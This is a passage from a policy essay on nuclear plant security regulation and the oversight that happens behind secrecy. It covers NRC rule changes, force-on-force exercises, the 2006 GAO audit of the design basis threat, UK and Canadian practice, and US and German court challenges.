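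The NRC answers that existing reactors would meet the new objective by continuing to prevent core damage. That is true of operators that keep their present programmes, but it doesn't rule out UCS's concern that an operator could use the new objective to justify protecting less.

UCS also objected to relying on local police, who have other duties, might arrive late, and may lack the training and resources to fight well-armed attackers. It did not mention that an operator would need the Commission's approval to rely on outside responders alone. But the public would struggle to judge whether the Commission was right to approve this at a particular site, because the police response time and the strength of the assumed attackers would be secret.

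UCS welcomed the stricter protection for HALEU but objected to particular relaxations. It could make most of its case from the public text, by comparing 25 rem with Three Mile Island and pointing out that the minimum number of responders would be removed. Without that minimum, a group like UCS will find it harder to show that a later change has weakened a site's defences.

### Whether the rule is final

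The NRC had not finalised the security proposal by late October 2026. gHale (2026) reported in *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* that the first major change to reactor regulations the agency had finalised under the executive order was a different rule, on the use of test data from government reactor programmes.

The order's deadline for finishing the overhaul was November 23, 2026, according to Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026), and an earlier NRC schedule gave the same date for the final security rule. Comments closed on July 27, and as of September 1 the agency had moved the rule's planned publication to January 12, 2027, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026). Until a final rule takes effect, the minimum of ten armed responders remains in force.

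### The United Kingdom

Britain had made a similar move in 2017, when its regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), replaced a more prescriptive set of model standards with its Security Assessment Principles. ONR revised them in 2022. Under the Nuclear Industries Security Regulations 2003, each civil nuclear site needs a security plan approved by ONR, and inspectors use the principles to judge whether the plan is good enough.

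The document has ten fundamental principles, covering subjects such as leadership, suppliers, computer security, the trustworthiness of staff, and policing. Operators decide how to satisfy them and must justify their choices to ONR. A separate, restricted government document describes the attackers operators should prepare for. It was long known as the Nuclear Industries Malicious Capabilities Planning Assumptions, and more recently as the UK Design Basis Threat.

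British readers, like American ones, therefore can't see how strong the assumed attackers are. But ONR publishes many of the technical guides its inspectors use, so outsiders can learn in some detail what an inspector should ask and what counts as a good answer. They can criticise the method even though they can't see the result at any site. The NRC could give the American public something similar if it replaced its prescriptive rules with equally detailed public guidance on how it will judge performance.

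The British approach to armed response also differs from the one UCS criticised. The Civil Nuclear Constabulary, a specialist armed police force, protects many of the most sensitive civil sites. Its officers work for a public body rather than the operator, but their main job is guarding nuclear sites and material, so they don't have the competing duties of a local police department.

### Canada

Canada has kept more prescriptive detail in its public rules. Its Nuclear Security Regulations date from 2000, and the government strengthened them considerably in 2006. The 2006 text requires high-security sites, which include nuclear power plants, to hold a security drill at least every 30 days and a larger exercise at least every two years. It also requires the ground around the protected area to be clear and well lit.

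The rule on armed response is performance-based. A high-security site must have its own response force, capable of an "effective intervention" against the DBT and any other credible threat. The regulations define this as one that is timely and powerful enough to prevent sabotage or theft, but they don't specify the number of responders.

The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, which regulates the sites, gives more detail in REGDOC-2.12.1, a document on high-security facilities. One volume covers the response force and the other covers security systems and devices. The commission publishes the titles but withholds the contents as "prescribed information", a legal category similar to SGI in the United States. Canadians can therefore learn that the document exists and what it covers, and can ask why the commission withholds it. The commission does publish its regulatory documents on subjects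 such as security clearances for site access and the protection of sealed radioactive sources.

Canada may also move further towards performance-based rules. In 2021, the commission began consulting on changes that would give operators more flexibility in how they meet the regulations.

### Which details are worth publishing

Outsiders learn a lot from rules that set a common standard without describing any particular site. For example, the dose limit allowed Lyman to explain what the new objective would permit, but it would not help an attacker cause a radioactive release. The same is true of rules on how often guards must train, who must approve reliance on outside police, and what method inspectors use. Rules about visible things, such as lighting, also reveal little.

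Other public wording is safe to publish mainly because it contains little information. Phrases such as "reasonable assurance", "adequate" distance and "effective intervention" matter in law, but they don't specify how strong a defence must be, so outsiders can't use them to judge a site.

The details that would help attackers most include the size and arrival time of a site's response force, its target sets and its uncorrected weaknesses. Most outsiders would have little use for these. But the DBT's numbers would be useful to both outsiders and attackers, and no wording of the public rule can give them to outsiders while keeping them from attackers.

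Whether to publish a minimum number of guards is harder to decide. Attackers can use it to learn the fewest responders to expect, which helps them more if many sites employ no more than the minimum. But the NRC has published the figure for years while keeping each site's actual number secret, and it did not cite secrecy as a reason for removing the minimum. The agency could keep ten as the normal minimum, allow exceptions for sites that justify them, and publish the number of exceptions without naming the sites. Operators of unusual reactors would have flexibility, and the public could still see how far the industry as a whole had moved from the old standard.

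## Who checks the part the public cannot see?

People who can't read the secret threat details or a site's security plan have to rely on others who can. In the United States, these are inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the teams that stage mock attacks, members of Congress and their auditors, and occasionally foreign experts.

| Who checks | What they see | What the public learns | Whom they depend on |
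|---|---|---|---|
| NRC inspectors | Security plans, equipment and guards at work | Numbers of findings and a rough grade for each reactor site | The NRC's commissioners, who approve the inspection programme |
| Mock attackers and the inspectors who judge them | How guards perform against the design basis threat (DBT) adversary | Yearly totals, without the names of sites that failed | The NRC, and an industry that manages the attackers |
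| Congress and its auditors | Classified reports and, for auditors, internal NRC papers | Unclassified versions of reports | The NRC, for information |
| Foreign experts on IAEA missions | The rules and sites the host asks them to review | Usually little, unless the host releases the report | The host government |

### The regulator's inspectors

Inspectors check areas such as access control, alarms, guard training and computer security. The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* for 2025 records 162 security inspections and 64 findings. The agency considered all but two of the findings to be of very low significance. Computer security accounted for 41 of the 61 findings at power plants.

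Findings fell by 48 percent from 2024, although inspections fell by only 10 percent. Sites may have become more secure, but in June 2025 the NRC also told inspectors to check only the minimum number of items each procedure called for, and it gives its changed approach to inspection as one reason for the drop in findings. Outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement is real, because the NRC doesn't publish the enclosure that contains the details of each finding.

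The public learns less about individual plants. The NRC grades reactor findings green, white, yellow or red, from least to most serious. For security findings, it discloses only whether each one is green or worse than green, and it withholds the details of the worse ones to avoid revealing weaknesses to attackers. Operators also publicly report one security indicator every quarter, on the availability of their intrusion detection systems.

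How much the inspectors can check depends on federal funding and on the NRC's commissioners. A lapse in federal funding stopped routine security inspections from October 1 to November 12, 2025. In February 2026, the NRC's staff proposed cutting security inspection at each plant from 287 hours a year to between 149 and 170, and the commissioners approved most of the plan in April. Resident inspectors, who are based at the plants, now do more of the routine security work. The NRC's new procedure for this work, *Security Operations* (2026), budgets 16 to 24 hours a year.

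Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists objects that resident inspectors are already overworked and have no specialised security training. NRC staff expected them to need only a little training. The staff also wanted to inspect computer security every three years instead of every two, because operators had improved. They acknowledged in *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) that weaknesses operators had missed could then go undiscovered for longer.

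### How a force-on-force exercise works

A force-on-force exercise tests whether a site's guards can stop the DBT adversary. In a 2026 background paper, the NRC's staff wrote that these exercises still reveal weaknesses that inspectors can't readily see in security plans. For example, after watching exercises, inspectors have advised operators on how guards should move and identify targets to avoid shooting each other.

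Until the NRC began changing the programme in 2026, its inspectors spent two separate weeks at each site. During the first, they toured the site, studied the operator's strategy and talked through possible attacks using a model of the plant. They then wrote scenarios to probe the site's weak points, with help from members of U.S. Special Operations Command. The mock attackers turned the scenarios into detailed missions for the inspectors to approve.

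The operator then had two weeks to prepare the simulations and the instructions for controllers, the people who follow the participants and enforce the rules. It could also object that a scenario was unrealistic or exceeded the DBT. Some of the operator's staff therefore knew the plan in advance, and the test depended on them not telling the guards.

During the second week on site, the attackers tried to reach the equipment in one of the plant's target sets. Both sides used blank-firing weapons and laser equipment that registered hits, while a separate group of guards protected the real plant. The inspectors then put each exercise into one of four categories:

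- **Effective:** the guards protected the target set.
- **Marginal:** the attackers simulated destroying part of the target set, but not all of it.
- **Ineffective:** the attackers simulated destroying or disabling the whole target set.
- **Indeterminate:** a problem with the exercise made the result unreliable.

Even in these NRC-led exercises, the industry manages the mock attackers. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI) manages one of the two teams, and the power companies Entergy and NextEra manage the other. NRC inspectors and military advisers supervise both teams to guard against conflicts of interest.

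### The early tests and their cancellation

The NRC began an earlier programme of mock attacks, the Operational Safeguards Response Evaluation, in 1991. Lyman (2026) reported in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* that the programme had tested 57 of the 68 plants then operating by 1998. At 27 of those 57 plants (47 percent), the guards failed to stop the attackers from simulating enough damage to cause a meltdown.

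According to the Committee to Bridge the Gap's *The NRC's Dirty Little Secret*, plant operators typically knew the date of a test six months ahead, and Lyman says they strengthened their security beforehand. The guards might have done worse against a surprise attack.

The NRC ended the programme in the summer of 1998. Its spokesmen gave budget reasons, but Lyman says the industry pushed for the closure because the results embarrassed it. David Orrik, who led the tests, objected through a formal procedure for staff who disagree with an agency decision. An NRC file list dates his dissent to August 1998 and includes a supporting message from a colleague who thought the terrorist threat had increased. The NRC's *Ad-Hoc Review Panel Report on the Differing Professional View* names three employees from a regional office alongside Orrik. Senior managers did not change their minds.

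The dissenters then took their concerns to the press. On November 3, 1998, the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Drops Anti-Terrorist Tests at Nuclear Plants* revealed that the government had ended its only programme for testing whether plants could repel armed terrorists. The NRC called such reports misleading because its other security inspections were continuing. The National Security Council, which advises the president, criticised the cancellation, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International.

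The objections had been in the agency's files for about three months when the newspaper report appeared. A week later, on November 10, the NRC's chairman, Shirley Ann Jackson, ordered the staff to restart the tests immediately, beginning with the 11 plants they had not yet reached. The NRC announced the order the same day (NRC, 1998). In a letter the following January, she wrote that the commissioners had not been involved in the original decision.

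The industry then proposed that operators run their own exercises while the NRC observed. Orrik dissented again, calling the idea a "meaningless NRC rubber-stamping of whatever the industry decided it could afford". Lyman says the NRC was about to adopt the proposal when the attacks of September 11, 2001 made weaker security politically unpopular. The agency suspended the mock attacks while it reviewed its security rules, and started a redesigned programme in November 2004.

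Congress made force-on-force exercises a legal requirement in the Energy Policy Act of 2005. The NRC must evaluate security at the sites it selects at least once every three years, and the evaluations must include exercises that simulate the DBT as fully as practicable. The NRC must also reduce any conflict of interest that could influence the results, "as the Commission determines to be necessary and appropriate".

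Accounts differ on how independent the early tests were. Lyman writes that the NRC provided the mock attackers and chose the scenarios. But in a 1999 letter, the NRC said that operators had supplied both the attackers and the guards, and that it had worked with the operators on the scenarios and then only observed. If the letter is right, the tests exposed failures at 27 plants even with attackers supplied by the operators, which would suggest that a hard scenario matters more than who plays the attackers.

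### What the NRC tells Congress about recent exercises

Each year the NRC must send two congressional committees a classified and an unclassified report on the results. In 2025 it carried out 18 force-on-force inspections, 17 at power plants and one at a fuel plant. Of the 33 exercises in these inspections, 30 were effective, one was marginal and two were ineffective. The NRC cancelled three more exercises, two because of bad weather and one because of a lapse in funding.

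From 2018 to 2025, the NRC recorded eight ineffective exercises, with no more than two in any year. If it inspected about 18 sites in each of those years, as it did in 2025, roughly 5.6 percent of inspections included a failure. That is near the low end of Lyman's estimate that five to ten percent of plants still fail each year.

This is far better than the 47 percent failure rate of the 1990s, and Lyman agrees that security performance has improved significantly. But the two figures come from different tests. The NRC has since strengthened the DBT, which should have made passing harder, and outsiders can't see how demanding the scenarios were in either period. The lower failure rate could reflect better guards, easier scenarios or both.

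The unclassified report leaves out which sites failed, how the attackers won and what the operators fixed. Every ineffective exercise since 2018, according to the report, led to a green finding, the least serious grade. A site could therefore lose an entire target set to mock attackers and still receive a grade that means "very low" security significance. The NRC says that inspectors promptly review any serious deficiency and that operators put temporary measures in place where needed, so the grade doesn't mean that the agency ignored the problem. But a reader who saw only the green finding would not guess that the plant's guards might have lost a mock attack.

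### The April 2026 decision

The NRC had been reducing its role in the exercises for years. Each inspection originally included three NRC-led exercises. That number fell to two in 2014 and to one in January 2026, when the NRC also planned to look more closely at an exercise run by the operator. NEI wanted to go further. In March 2025, it proposed that operators write the scenarios for the NRC to approve, and in July it asked the agency to stop leading exercises at operating plants.

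In February 2026, the NRC's staff recommended returning to two exercises in each three-yearly inspection, because a single exercise might end quickly or test only one line of attack. They also wanted to give operators a larger role. The NRC would choose the targets, the direction of attack and the adversary's attributes, and the operator could then write the scenario, subject to NRC approval.

The commissioners accepted the larger role for operators but rejected the second NRC-led exercise. According to the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), dated April 2, the agency will lead one exercise at each site during the 2026–2028 cycle and inspect another that the operator conducts. After that, the operator will conduct a single exercise and the NRC will only observe it. The staff, who had not offered this option, must present a plan for the change by June 2028.

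Jeremy Groom, acting director of the NRC's reactor regulation office, told Nuclear News that operators know their plants better than the agency does, so their involvement would make scenarios more realistic. He said the NRC would still choose the target. The NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026) says the revised process keeps the agency's authority to review and approve scenarios. Those assurances fit the present cycle, but the commissioners' memo doesn't specify who will choose the targets once operators conduct the only exercise.

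The commissioners also agreed to stop labelling exercises effective or ineffective. The staff argued that the labels encouraged a "win or lose" mindset and disputes over scenarios, and that pauses and simulations could distort the result. Under the new approach, an ineffective exercise will not by itself count as a violation, but operators must still correct any weaknesses found. Groom expects both sides to focus more on learning.

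This argument has some merit. An operator that fears a bad grade has a reason to contest a difficult scenario. Without that fear, it may be more willing to try an attack it could lose. But the staff noted that the NRC would no longer formally determine outcomes, so it would have to change the format of its annual report to Congress. The public would then lose the yearly count of failures, its main figure for judging how well guards perform.

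The NRC also plans to limit how many of the DBT's attributes a test scenario can combine, using a scoring system that the industry is developing. It will stop physically testing certain tactics that are hard to simulate fairly. The staff admitted that both changes could make it look as if the exercises don't test the whole DBT. They expect the scoring system to keep scenarios challenging but realistic, and other inspections to cover the omitted tactics.

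Lyman's criticism is mainly about independence. In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026), he compared the future exercises to professional wrestling and said the conflicts of interest would violate the NRC's mandate from Congress. The staff's background paper supports part of his case. It lists three protections against conflicts of interest in NRC-led exercises: independent mock attackers, standard laser equipment, and scenarios that the NRC develops. None applies when the agency observes an operator's own exercise.

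His legal argument is less certain. The law requires the NRC to conduct security evaluations that include force-on-force exercises, but it doesn't explicitly require the agency to lead the exercises. It also lets the commissioners decide how to reduce conflicts of interest, and they could add new protections before 2029. The commissioners have told the staff to adjust oversight promptly if performance declines significantly, but a decline will be harder to notice without outcome labels.

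### The 2006 audit

Inspections and mock attacks test a site against the DBT, so they can't show whether the DBT itself is demanding enough. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined that question when a House subcommittee asked it to investigate how the NRC had revised the DBT in 2003. GAO's *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006) presents the results publicly, and a classified version contained more detail.

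GAO's auditors had much better access than the public. They compared drafts of the DBT, read the commissioners' voting records and interviewed three of the four commissioners who took part. The NRC had blacked out other agencies' classified information, but the auditors picked passages they wanted to see, and all but one of the agencies agreed to release them. The auditors also visited four plants and watched three force-on-force inspections at two others.

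They concluded that the process was "generally logical and well defined". The NRC's threat analysts had screened intelligence about terrorists' capabilities and recommended what to include. But in January 2003 the agency sent a draft to the industry and other interested parties, and the same analysts collected the comments while still assessing the threat.

NEI objected to the size of the vehicle bomb and to several weapons. It argued that defending against one of these weapons would cost each site $1 million to $7 million at first and up to $2 million a year afterwards. The analysts then reduced the bomb to the size NEI had proposed and removed some of the weapons. They kept some items that NEI opposed, including an insider who joins the attack violently.

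GAO found that this process "created the appearance" of industry influence on the threat assessment, but it did not establish that industry pressure had caused the changes. Danielle Brian of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, went further than GAO, saying in the *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian before House Subcommittee on National Security* that the audit detailed the industry's "inappropriate influence".

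The NRC replied that the changes came from further analysis of the intelligence and of what defences were reasonable. It said it had deliberately consulted the industry during the threat assessment to speed up the work after the September 11 attacks, but had since returned to its usual practice of consulting the industry afterwards. GAO still thought a different office should handle the industry's comments, because threat assessment is continuous.

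The commissioners themselves removed two more weapons that the analysts had recommended, and the memo recording the decision gave no reason. GAO accepted that commissioners may consider what a private guard force can reasonably defend against, but it found no agreed criteria for deciding this. The NRC answered that detailed criteria could unduly restrict the commissioners, and that they had explained their reasons in their voting records. According to GAO, those records showed that individual commissioners relied on different factors, including cost.

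The NRC later said that it had not considered economic factors when it wrote the 2007 regulation, which reflected requirements in force since 2003. GAO's audit doesn't disprove this, but it shows that the commissioners had NEI's cost estimates in 2003. One commissioner told the auditors that he had supported including a weapon because he thought the defence against it was affordable. The public could not have learned this from the regulation or the NRC's explanation of it.

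GAO later marked all three of its recommendations as implemented. The NRC assigned the first evaluation of industry comments to another branch, and it issued better instructions for the controllers in mock attacks. The evidence that it implemented the third recommendation, which called for explicit criteria, is weaker. GAO closed that recommendation after the 2007 rule, citing the rule's new threat elements and a clarification about attacks by foreign military organisations. Neither gives the commissioners a way to weigh cost against a credible threat.

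GAO's visits also provided a rare outside check on the mock attacks. At one site, attackers entered the protected area in all three exercises and reached their targets in two, although it was unclear in those two whether guards had already stopped them. The NRC required extra equipment at once and scheduled another inspection. The operator spent $37 million on improvements in six months, and its guards then defended the site adequately.

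The auditors also noticed problems with the tests. Some controllers at that site were volunteers with no security background, and at two inspections guards might have picked up clues about the mock attack. An operator has little reason to report such faults, and an inspector who is used to the routine may overlook them.

### Invited foreign reviewers

The IAEA organises its peer reviews through the International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS). In Romania, a team of one IAEA employee and experts from eight countries reviewed the national rules and visited a nuclear power plant and a fuel plant, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *International experts assess Romania's nuclear security*.

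The host government controls most of the process. It decides whether to invite a team and which of five modules to include: the national system, a nuclear site, transport, radioactive sources or computer security. A country could therefore invite foreign experts to review its transport rules and leave out a reactor that worries its neighbours. The team's report is confidential unless the host releases it, and the host doesn't have to follow its recommendations or suggestions.

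Confidentiality helps because a government is more likely to show its problems to foreigners if they won't publish them. The Stanley Center (2019), a policy organisation, argued that more missions could uncover weaknesses and strengthen confidence, at home and abroad, that a country's protection works. The argument about weaknesses is stronger, because a host can fix a problem without telling anyone, while other countries that haven't seen the report learn mainly that a visit took place.

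Some of what the teams learn does reach other countries. The IAEA has published good practices from 100 missions in its *International Physical Protection Advisory Service*. Other states can copy these practices, but won't learn from them about mistakes they may be making.

### Can cleared overseers replace public ones?

People with access can make checks that the public cannot, such as comparing drafts of the DBT or noticing that a mock attack had untrained controllers. Cleared overseers have also improved the system without much public pressure for each change. In 2003, for instance, GAO recommended more frequent exercises and laser equipment, and the NRC adopted both.

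Their record is worse when their own agency wants to weaken the check. In 1998, Orrik and his colleagues had all the access they needed but lost the argument inside the NRC. The press report succeeded without revealing how to attack any particular plant. Readers only had to know that the government had been testing the guards, that the guards often failed, and that the tests had stopped.

GAO is better placed to check the secret details than an agency's own staff, because it answers to Congress and the NRC can't cancel its audits. But it can only recommend changes, and it usually needs someone in Congress to be interested. A subcommittee already worried about security requested the 2006 audit. GAO may not look at the DBT again for years if legislators are more concerned about the cost of regulation than about security.

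Publicity doesn't guarantee a good outcome either. The NRC published the staff's proposal and the commissioners' decision in 2026, and Lyman criticised the decision within days, but as of September the decision still stood. Critics in 1998 could point to a striking failure rate and had support from the National Security Council, whereas in 2026 failures were rare and the president had ordered the NRC to reduce burdens on the industry.

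The hidden checks have worked best when someone other than the operator designed a difficult test, the operator had to fix the problems it revealed, and outsiders could follow the results over time. The 2026 changes weaken the first and third conditions. Congress could keep the results visible to outsiders without publishing any site's weaknesses by requiring the unclassified report to state how often mock attackers reached a complete target set, whatever the NRC calls the exercise.

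## What can citizens and courts do about rules they cannot read?

People who think a nearby nuclear site is badly protected can ask the regulator for a stronger rule or go to court. Either way, they have to argue about attackers and defences that the government won't describe to them. Judges usually rely on each side to find mistakes in the other's evidence, but here the challengers can't see the government's evidence. A judge must then either decide without it or read it in private, with nobody there to point out any mistakes.

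Secrecy also strengthens the deference courts already give to expert agencies. An American court will generally overturn an agency's technical decision only if it is "arbitrary and capricious", for example because the agency ignored an important problem or contradicted its own evidence. Challengers who can't read the evidence will struggle to show that the agency did either.

### Diablo Canyon and the duty to study an attack

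In December 2001, Pacific Gas and Electric applied to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for a licence to store spent fuel in dry casks at its Diablo Canyon plant in California. San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, a local group, asked the NRC to study how an attack on the storage site would affect the surrounding area, and the Sierra Club and a resident joined the request. They relied on the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of major decisions and to show the public that they have done so.

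The NRC refused the request and granted the licence. It argued that an attack was too remote a consequence of licensing the store, that nobody could calculate the risk, and that the law did not require a worst-case analysis. It also argued that a public process was the wrong place for sensitive security questions.

In *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2006), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit found all four reasons unreasonable. The NRC had called attacks remote and speculative, which the judges could not reconcile with the "top to bottom" security review it was conducting because of them. They said the agency didn't need an exact probability to study the likely effects, since it already required sites to analyze possible attacks. They also noted that the group had asked for a range of likely effects, not the worst imaginable one.

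On secrecy, the Ninth Circuit relied on a 1981 Supreme Court case about a Navy site in Hawaii that could store nuclear weapons. The Navy had to consider environmental effects even if it could not publish its analysis. The Ninth Circuit concluded that security concerns may change the procedure but don't excuse an agency from following the law. It added that residents can still give the agency information even if they can't read the result, and that the NRC had not explained why it was unwilling to hear them.

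The group also lost a second claim, for a hearing on the security of the whole plant, because licensing hearings can't consider challenges to the NRC's rules. Someone who thinks the design basis threat (DBT) is too weak has to petition for a new rule, as the Committee to Bridge the Gap did in 2004. If the NRC rejects the petition, the petitioner can ask a court to review the rejection.

The Supreme Court declined to review the 2006 ruling, as a later NRC court filing records, but the ruling does not apply nationwide. In March 2009, another federal appeals court, the Third Circuit, rejected New Jersey's argument that the NRC had to study an airborne attack before renewing the Oyster Creek plant's licence. The environmental law blog post *NEPA and terrorism* (Legal Planet, 2009) pointed out that the two courts disagreed. Whether residents can insist on such a study therefore depends on where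 they live.

### Diablo Canyon and the closed hearing

The NRC then did the analysis. In August 2007, its staff concluded that even the most severe plausible attack would probably expose the nearest resident to much less than 5 rem of radiation, and that the store would have no significant effect on the environment. The staff withheld the attack scenarios and the assumed size of the radioactive release.

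Mothers for Peace suspected that the estimate was so low because the staff had left out a more damaging kind of attack. To test this, the group asked to see the underlying studies in a closed hearing. The NRC refused, but ordered its staff to list the documents they had used and give the legal ground for withholding each one. The group could dispute those grounds, and a presiding officer reviewed them and checked whether the list was complete, but the group still could not read the documents.

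In *San Luis Obispo Mothers v. NRC* (2011), the Ninth Circuit held that the group had no right to a closed hearing. NEPA doesn't require hearings at all, and its disclosure rules follow the Freedom of Information Act, which exempts classified and legally protected information. The Atomic Energy Act gives affected people a right to a hearing but doesn't specify what the hearing must contain. The court therefore left the decision to the NRC, which had concluded that the risks of sharing the information outweighed any benefit, even if the recipients were legally bound to protect it.

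The court accepted that the NRC might already have procedures for closed hearings, and that the group's lawyer and expert might hold the necessary clearances, but neither point affected its decision. The judges questioned the NRC's argument that considering so many possible attacks would be impracticable, because the agency can narrow the issues in a hearing. But they accepted its argument about secrecy.

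The judges also found that the NRC had considered the scenario that worried Mothers for Peace, because the staff knew of it and had assured the commissioners that it didn't change the result. The group had won the right to an analysis in 2006, but five years later it still could not check whether the analysis was sound.

Access is easier in some other NRC proceedings, because the rules on Safeguards Information (SGI) let qualified people in a licensing hearing see protected documents they need to make their case. The 2011 ruling leaves this access in place but lets the NRC deny it in disputes over the environmental effects of an attack.

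### Air attack and the design basis threat

Between the two Diablo Canyon rulings, the same court heard a challenge to the DBT itself. Mothers for Peace, the advocacy group Public Citizen and the State of New York objected to the NRC's decision to exclude air attack from its 2007 rule. They argued that the decision left the public without adequate protection and that the agency had improperly relied on information the public could not see.

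In *Public Citizen v. NRC* (2009), the Ninth Circuit upheld the rule by two votes to one. The majority accepted the NRC's argument that the DBT should cover only what private guards can reasonably be expected to fight, and it compared an aircraft used as a weapon to a missile. It also held that the NRC could rely on other federal agencies to prevent such attacks and on the plants to limit the damage.

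All three judges rejected the objection that the NRC had relied on non-public information. Congress had expressly allowed the agency to withhold safeguards information (SGI), and the majority noted that the agency may use its own files and expertise when it writes a rule. Citizens' groups had called this reliance secret rulemaking, but after the ruling they could not overturn a security rule merely because some of the evidence for it was secret.

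Judge Sidney Thomas dissented on the question of air attack. The NRC had said its own engineering studies confirmed that an aircraft strike was unlikely to both damage a reactor core and cause a dangerous release. Thomas wrote that every other study in the record, including some the NRC had commissioned, supported the opposite conclusion, and that the agency had not even mentioned them. The NRC also had not offered to let the judges read its own studies in private, "even in redacted form", so they had to accept its description "on faith".

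His objection is persuasive because it holds whether or not the NRC was right. If the secret studies supported the agency, it could have shown them to three federal judges without telling the public anything. The majority did not ask for them. It found the NRC's conclusion plausible on the available evidence, which was enough under the "arbitrary and capricious" test.

The challengers also alleged that the NRC had improperly considered cost. The majority said the allegation had "no basis in the record", meaning the material before the court. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) had reported in 2006 that some commissioners considered cost when they set the 2003 DBT. GAO's finding concerned other weapons and an earlier decision, so it might not have changed the outcome. But it suggests that a court can miss things auditors find if it sees only what the agency cites.

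### The Brunsbüttel judgment

A homeowner in Germany got further. In November 2003, the Federal Office for Radiation Protection licensed a spent fuel store beside the Brunsbüttel nuclear plant, north-west of Hamburg, for 40 years and up to 80 casks. The homeowner, who lived about six kilometres away, sued in February 2004. German law allows such a store only if it has the "required protection" against disruption and other interference by third parties, and he argued that this one did not.

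He first had to show that the requirement protected him personally. The higher administrative court in Schleswig ruled against him in January 2007, but the Bundesverwaltungsgericht (2008), Germany's Federal Administrative Court, set that judgment aside and sent the case back. It held that neighbours can rely in court on the duty to protect a store from attack and don't have to leave the matter to the authorities.

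The next obstacle was access to evidence. The Schleswig court asked the federal office for its June 2003 expert study on attacks with armour-piercing weapons, and the office supplied a copy with large parts removed. According to the court's judgment (Schleswig-Holsteinisches Oberverwaltungsgericht, 2013), the claimant argued that the judges could not find the office's assessment legally sound without knowing what kind of attack it had assumed. From the passages that remained, he inferred that the study assumed too few attackers and outdated weapons. He also submitted two studies by independent experts, who had worked from public information.

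If a ministry refuses to give documents to a German court, a party can ask a separate panel of judges to read them in private. The panel decides only whether the refusal is lawful. If it is, the judges hearing the case never see the documents. In a 2012 case about another store, *Atomrechtliche Genehmigung; Aufbewahrung von Kernbrennstoffen aus dem Kernkraftwerk Unterweser im dazugehörigen Standortzwischenlager*, the Bundesverwaltungsgericht ruled that a court may not avoid this procedure by declaring all the withheld papers irrelevant.

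On June 19, 2013, the Schleswig court annulled the Brunsbüttel licence. The state government later explained the decision in an answer to the state parliament, the Schleswig-Holsteinischer Landtag. The court had found that the federal office did not sufficiently investigate and assess the risks of a deliberate aircraft crash and an attack with armour-piercing weapons, but it had not found that the store was unsafe.

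That distinction helps explain how a challenger could win without seeing the secret details. The court examined how thoroughly officials had investigated, which it could do without deciding how strong the defences were. Withholding the evidence can also hurt the government in such a case, because officials may be unable to answer a neighbour's serious doubt without the passages they have removed.

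Germany's Federal Administrative Court (Bundesverwaltungsgericht) upheld the judgment on January 8, 2015, and found nothing wrong with the lower court's legal reasoning on armour-piercing weapons. Later that month, state legislator Flemming Meyer complained in *Flemming Meyer zur Situation der Castoren im Zwischenlager Brunsbüttel* that officials had refused to show the licensing papers even to a German court.

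Nine casks were already in the store at the time of the 2013 judgment, and they had nowhere else to go. On January 16, 2015, the state's environment ministry, then called MELUR, issued an order letting them stay for up to three years if the operator kept to the terms of the annulled licence (MELUR 2015). The operator applied for a new licence that November. BASE, the federal office that now handles such applications, dated its environmental assessment September 26, 2025 (*Standort-Zwischenlager Brunsbüttel*, 2025). The claimant had won after 11 years in court, and more than ten years later officials were still working through the replacement application.

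### The 2021 amendment

The German government responded by changing the Atomic Energy Act. The environment ministry's first draft, *Entwurf eines Siebzehnten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Atomgesetzes* (2020), described "required protection" as an open term that somebody has to define. The amendment put more of the existing security practice into the statute. It also strengthened the *Funktionsvorbehalt*, the principle that the authorities, not the courts, assess the threat and decide what protection it requires.

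Courts had already accepted a version of this principle. They would not replace the authorities' assessment with their own, but they would check whether officials had investigated enough and avoided arbitrary assumptions. The Brunsbüttel licence had failed because officials had not investigated enough. Opponents, including the lawyer who had brought the Brunsbüttel case, thought the amendment went further than the old principle and was unconstitutional, because Germany's constitution guarantees people access to a court when the state violates their rights.

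Supporters gave two main reasons. Compagnini, an official in North Rhine-Westphalia's economics ministry, told the Bundestag, the federal parliament, that the authorities have the resources and experts to set the highest standard of security. That is a good reason for judges not to choose the assumed weapons themselves, but a weaker reason to stop them checking whether officials did their work properly. Posser, a lawyer who also gave evidence, argued that the amendment was democratic because elected legislators were taking responsibility for the authorities' assessment. But those legislators voted on a general rule, and most of them will never see the assumptions behind a particular site's protection.

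The governing coalition parties and the far-right AfD supported the bill in committee, according to the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Umwelt, Naturschutz und nukleare Sicherheit* (2021). The environment committee of the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the states, proposed adding a section on producing documents when third parties challenge a licence (*Empfehlungen der Ausschüsse*, 2021). Under this proposal, the judges hearing the case would read the secret papers themselves, instead of leaving them to a separate panel. Anti-nuclear campaigners called this a bad compromise because judges who had read everything could still check only for arbitrary decisions.

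Courts have since begun to work out how much they can still review. VGH München's *Urteil v. 08.04.2024* (2024), on a Bavarian store, gave only limited scrutiny to the authority's choice of attack scenarios. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof Baden-Württemberg (2024), considering the store at Philippsburg, thought that the key provision, section 44(3), probably had to be interpreted consistently with the constitution. That would presumably keep some role for the courts.

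### The security findings that disappeared

Most people never sue. They depend on what the regulator chooses to publish. In 2000, the NRC began putting graded inspection findings for each reactor, including security findings, on its website. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, it took the whole site offline for a review and restored it in stages.

In August 2004, the NRC announced that it would no longer publish the security findings, saying that people planning an attack might use them. The commissioners said they had spent months weighing this risk against their commitment to openness. A resident could still look up a plant's safety record but could not learn whether inspectors had found any problem with its guards, alarms or barriers.

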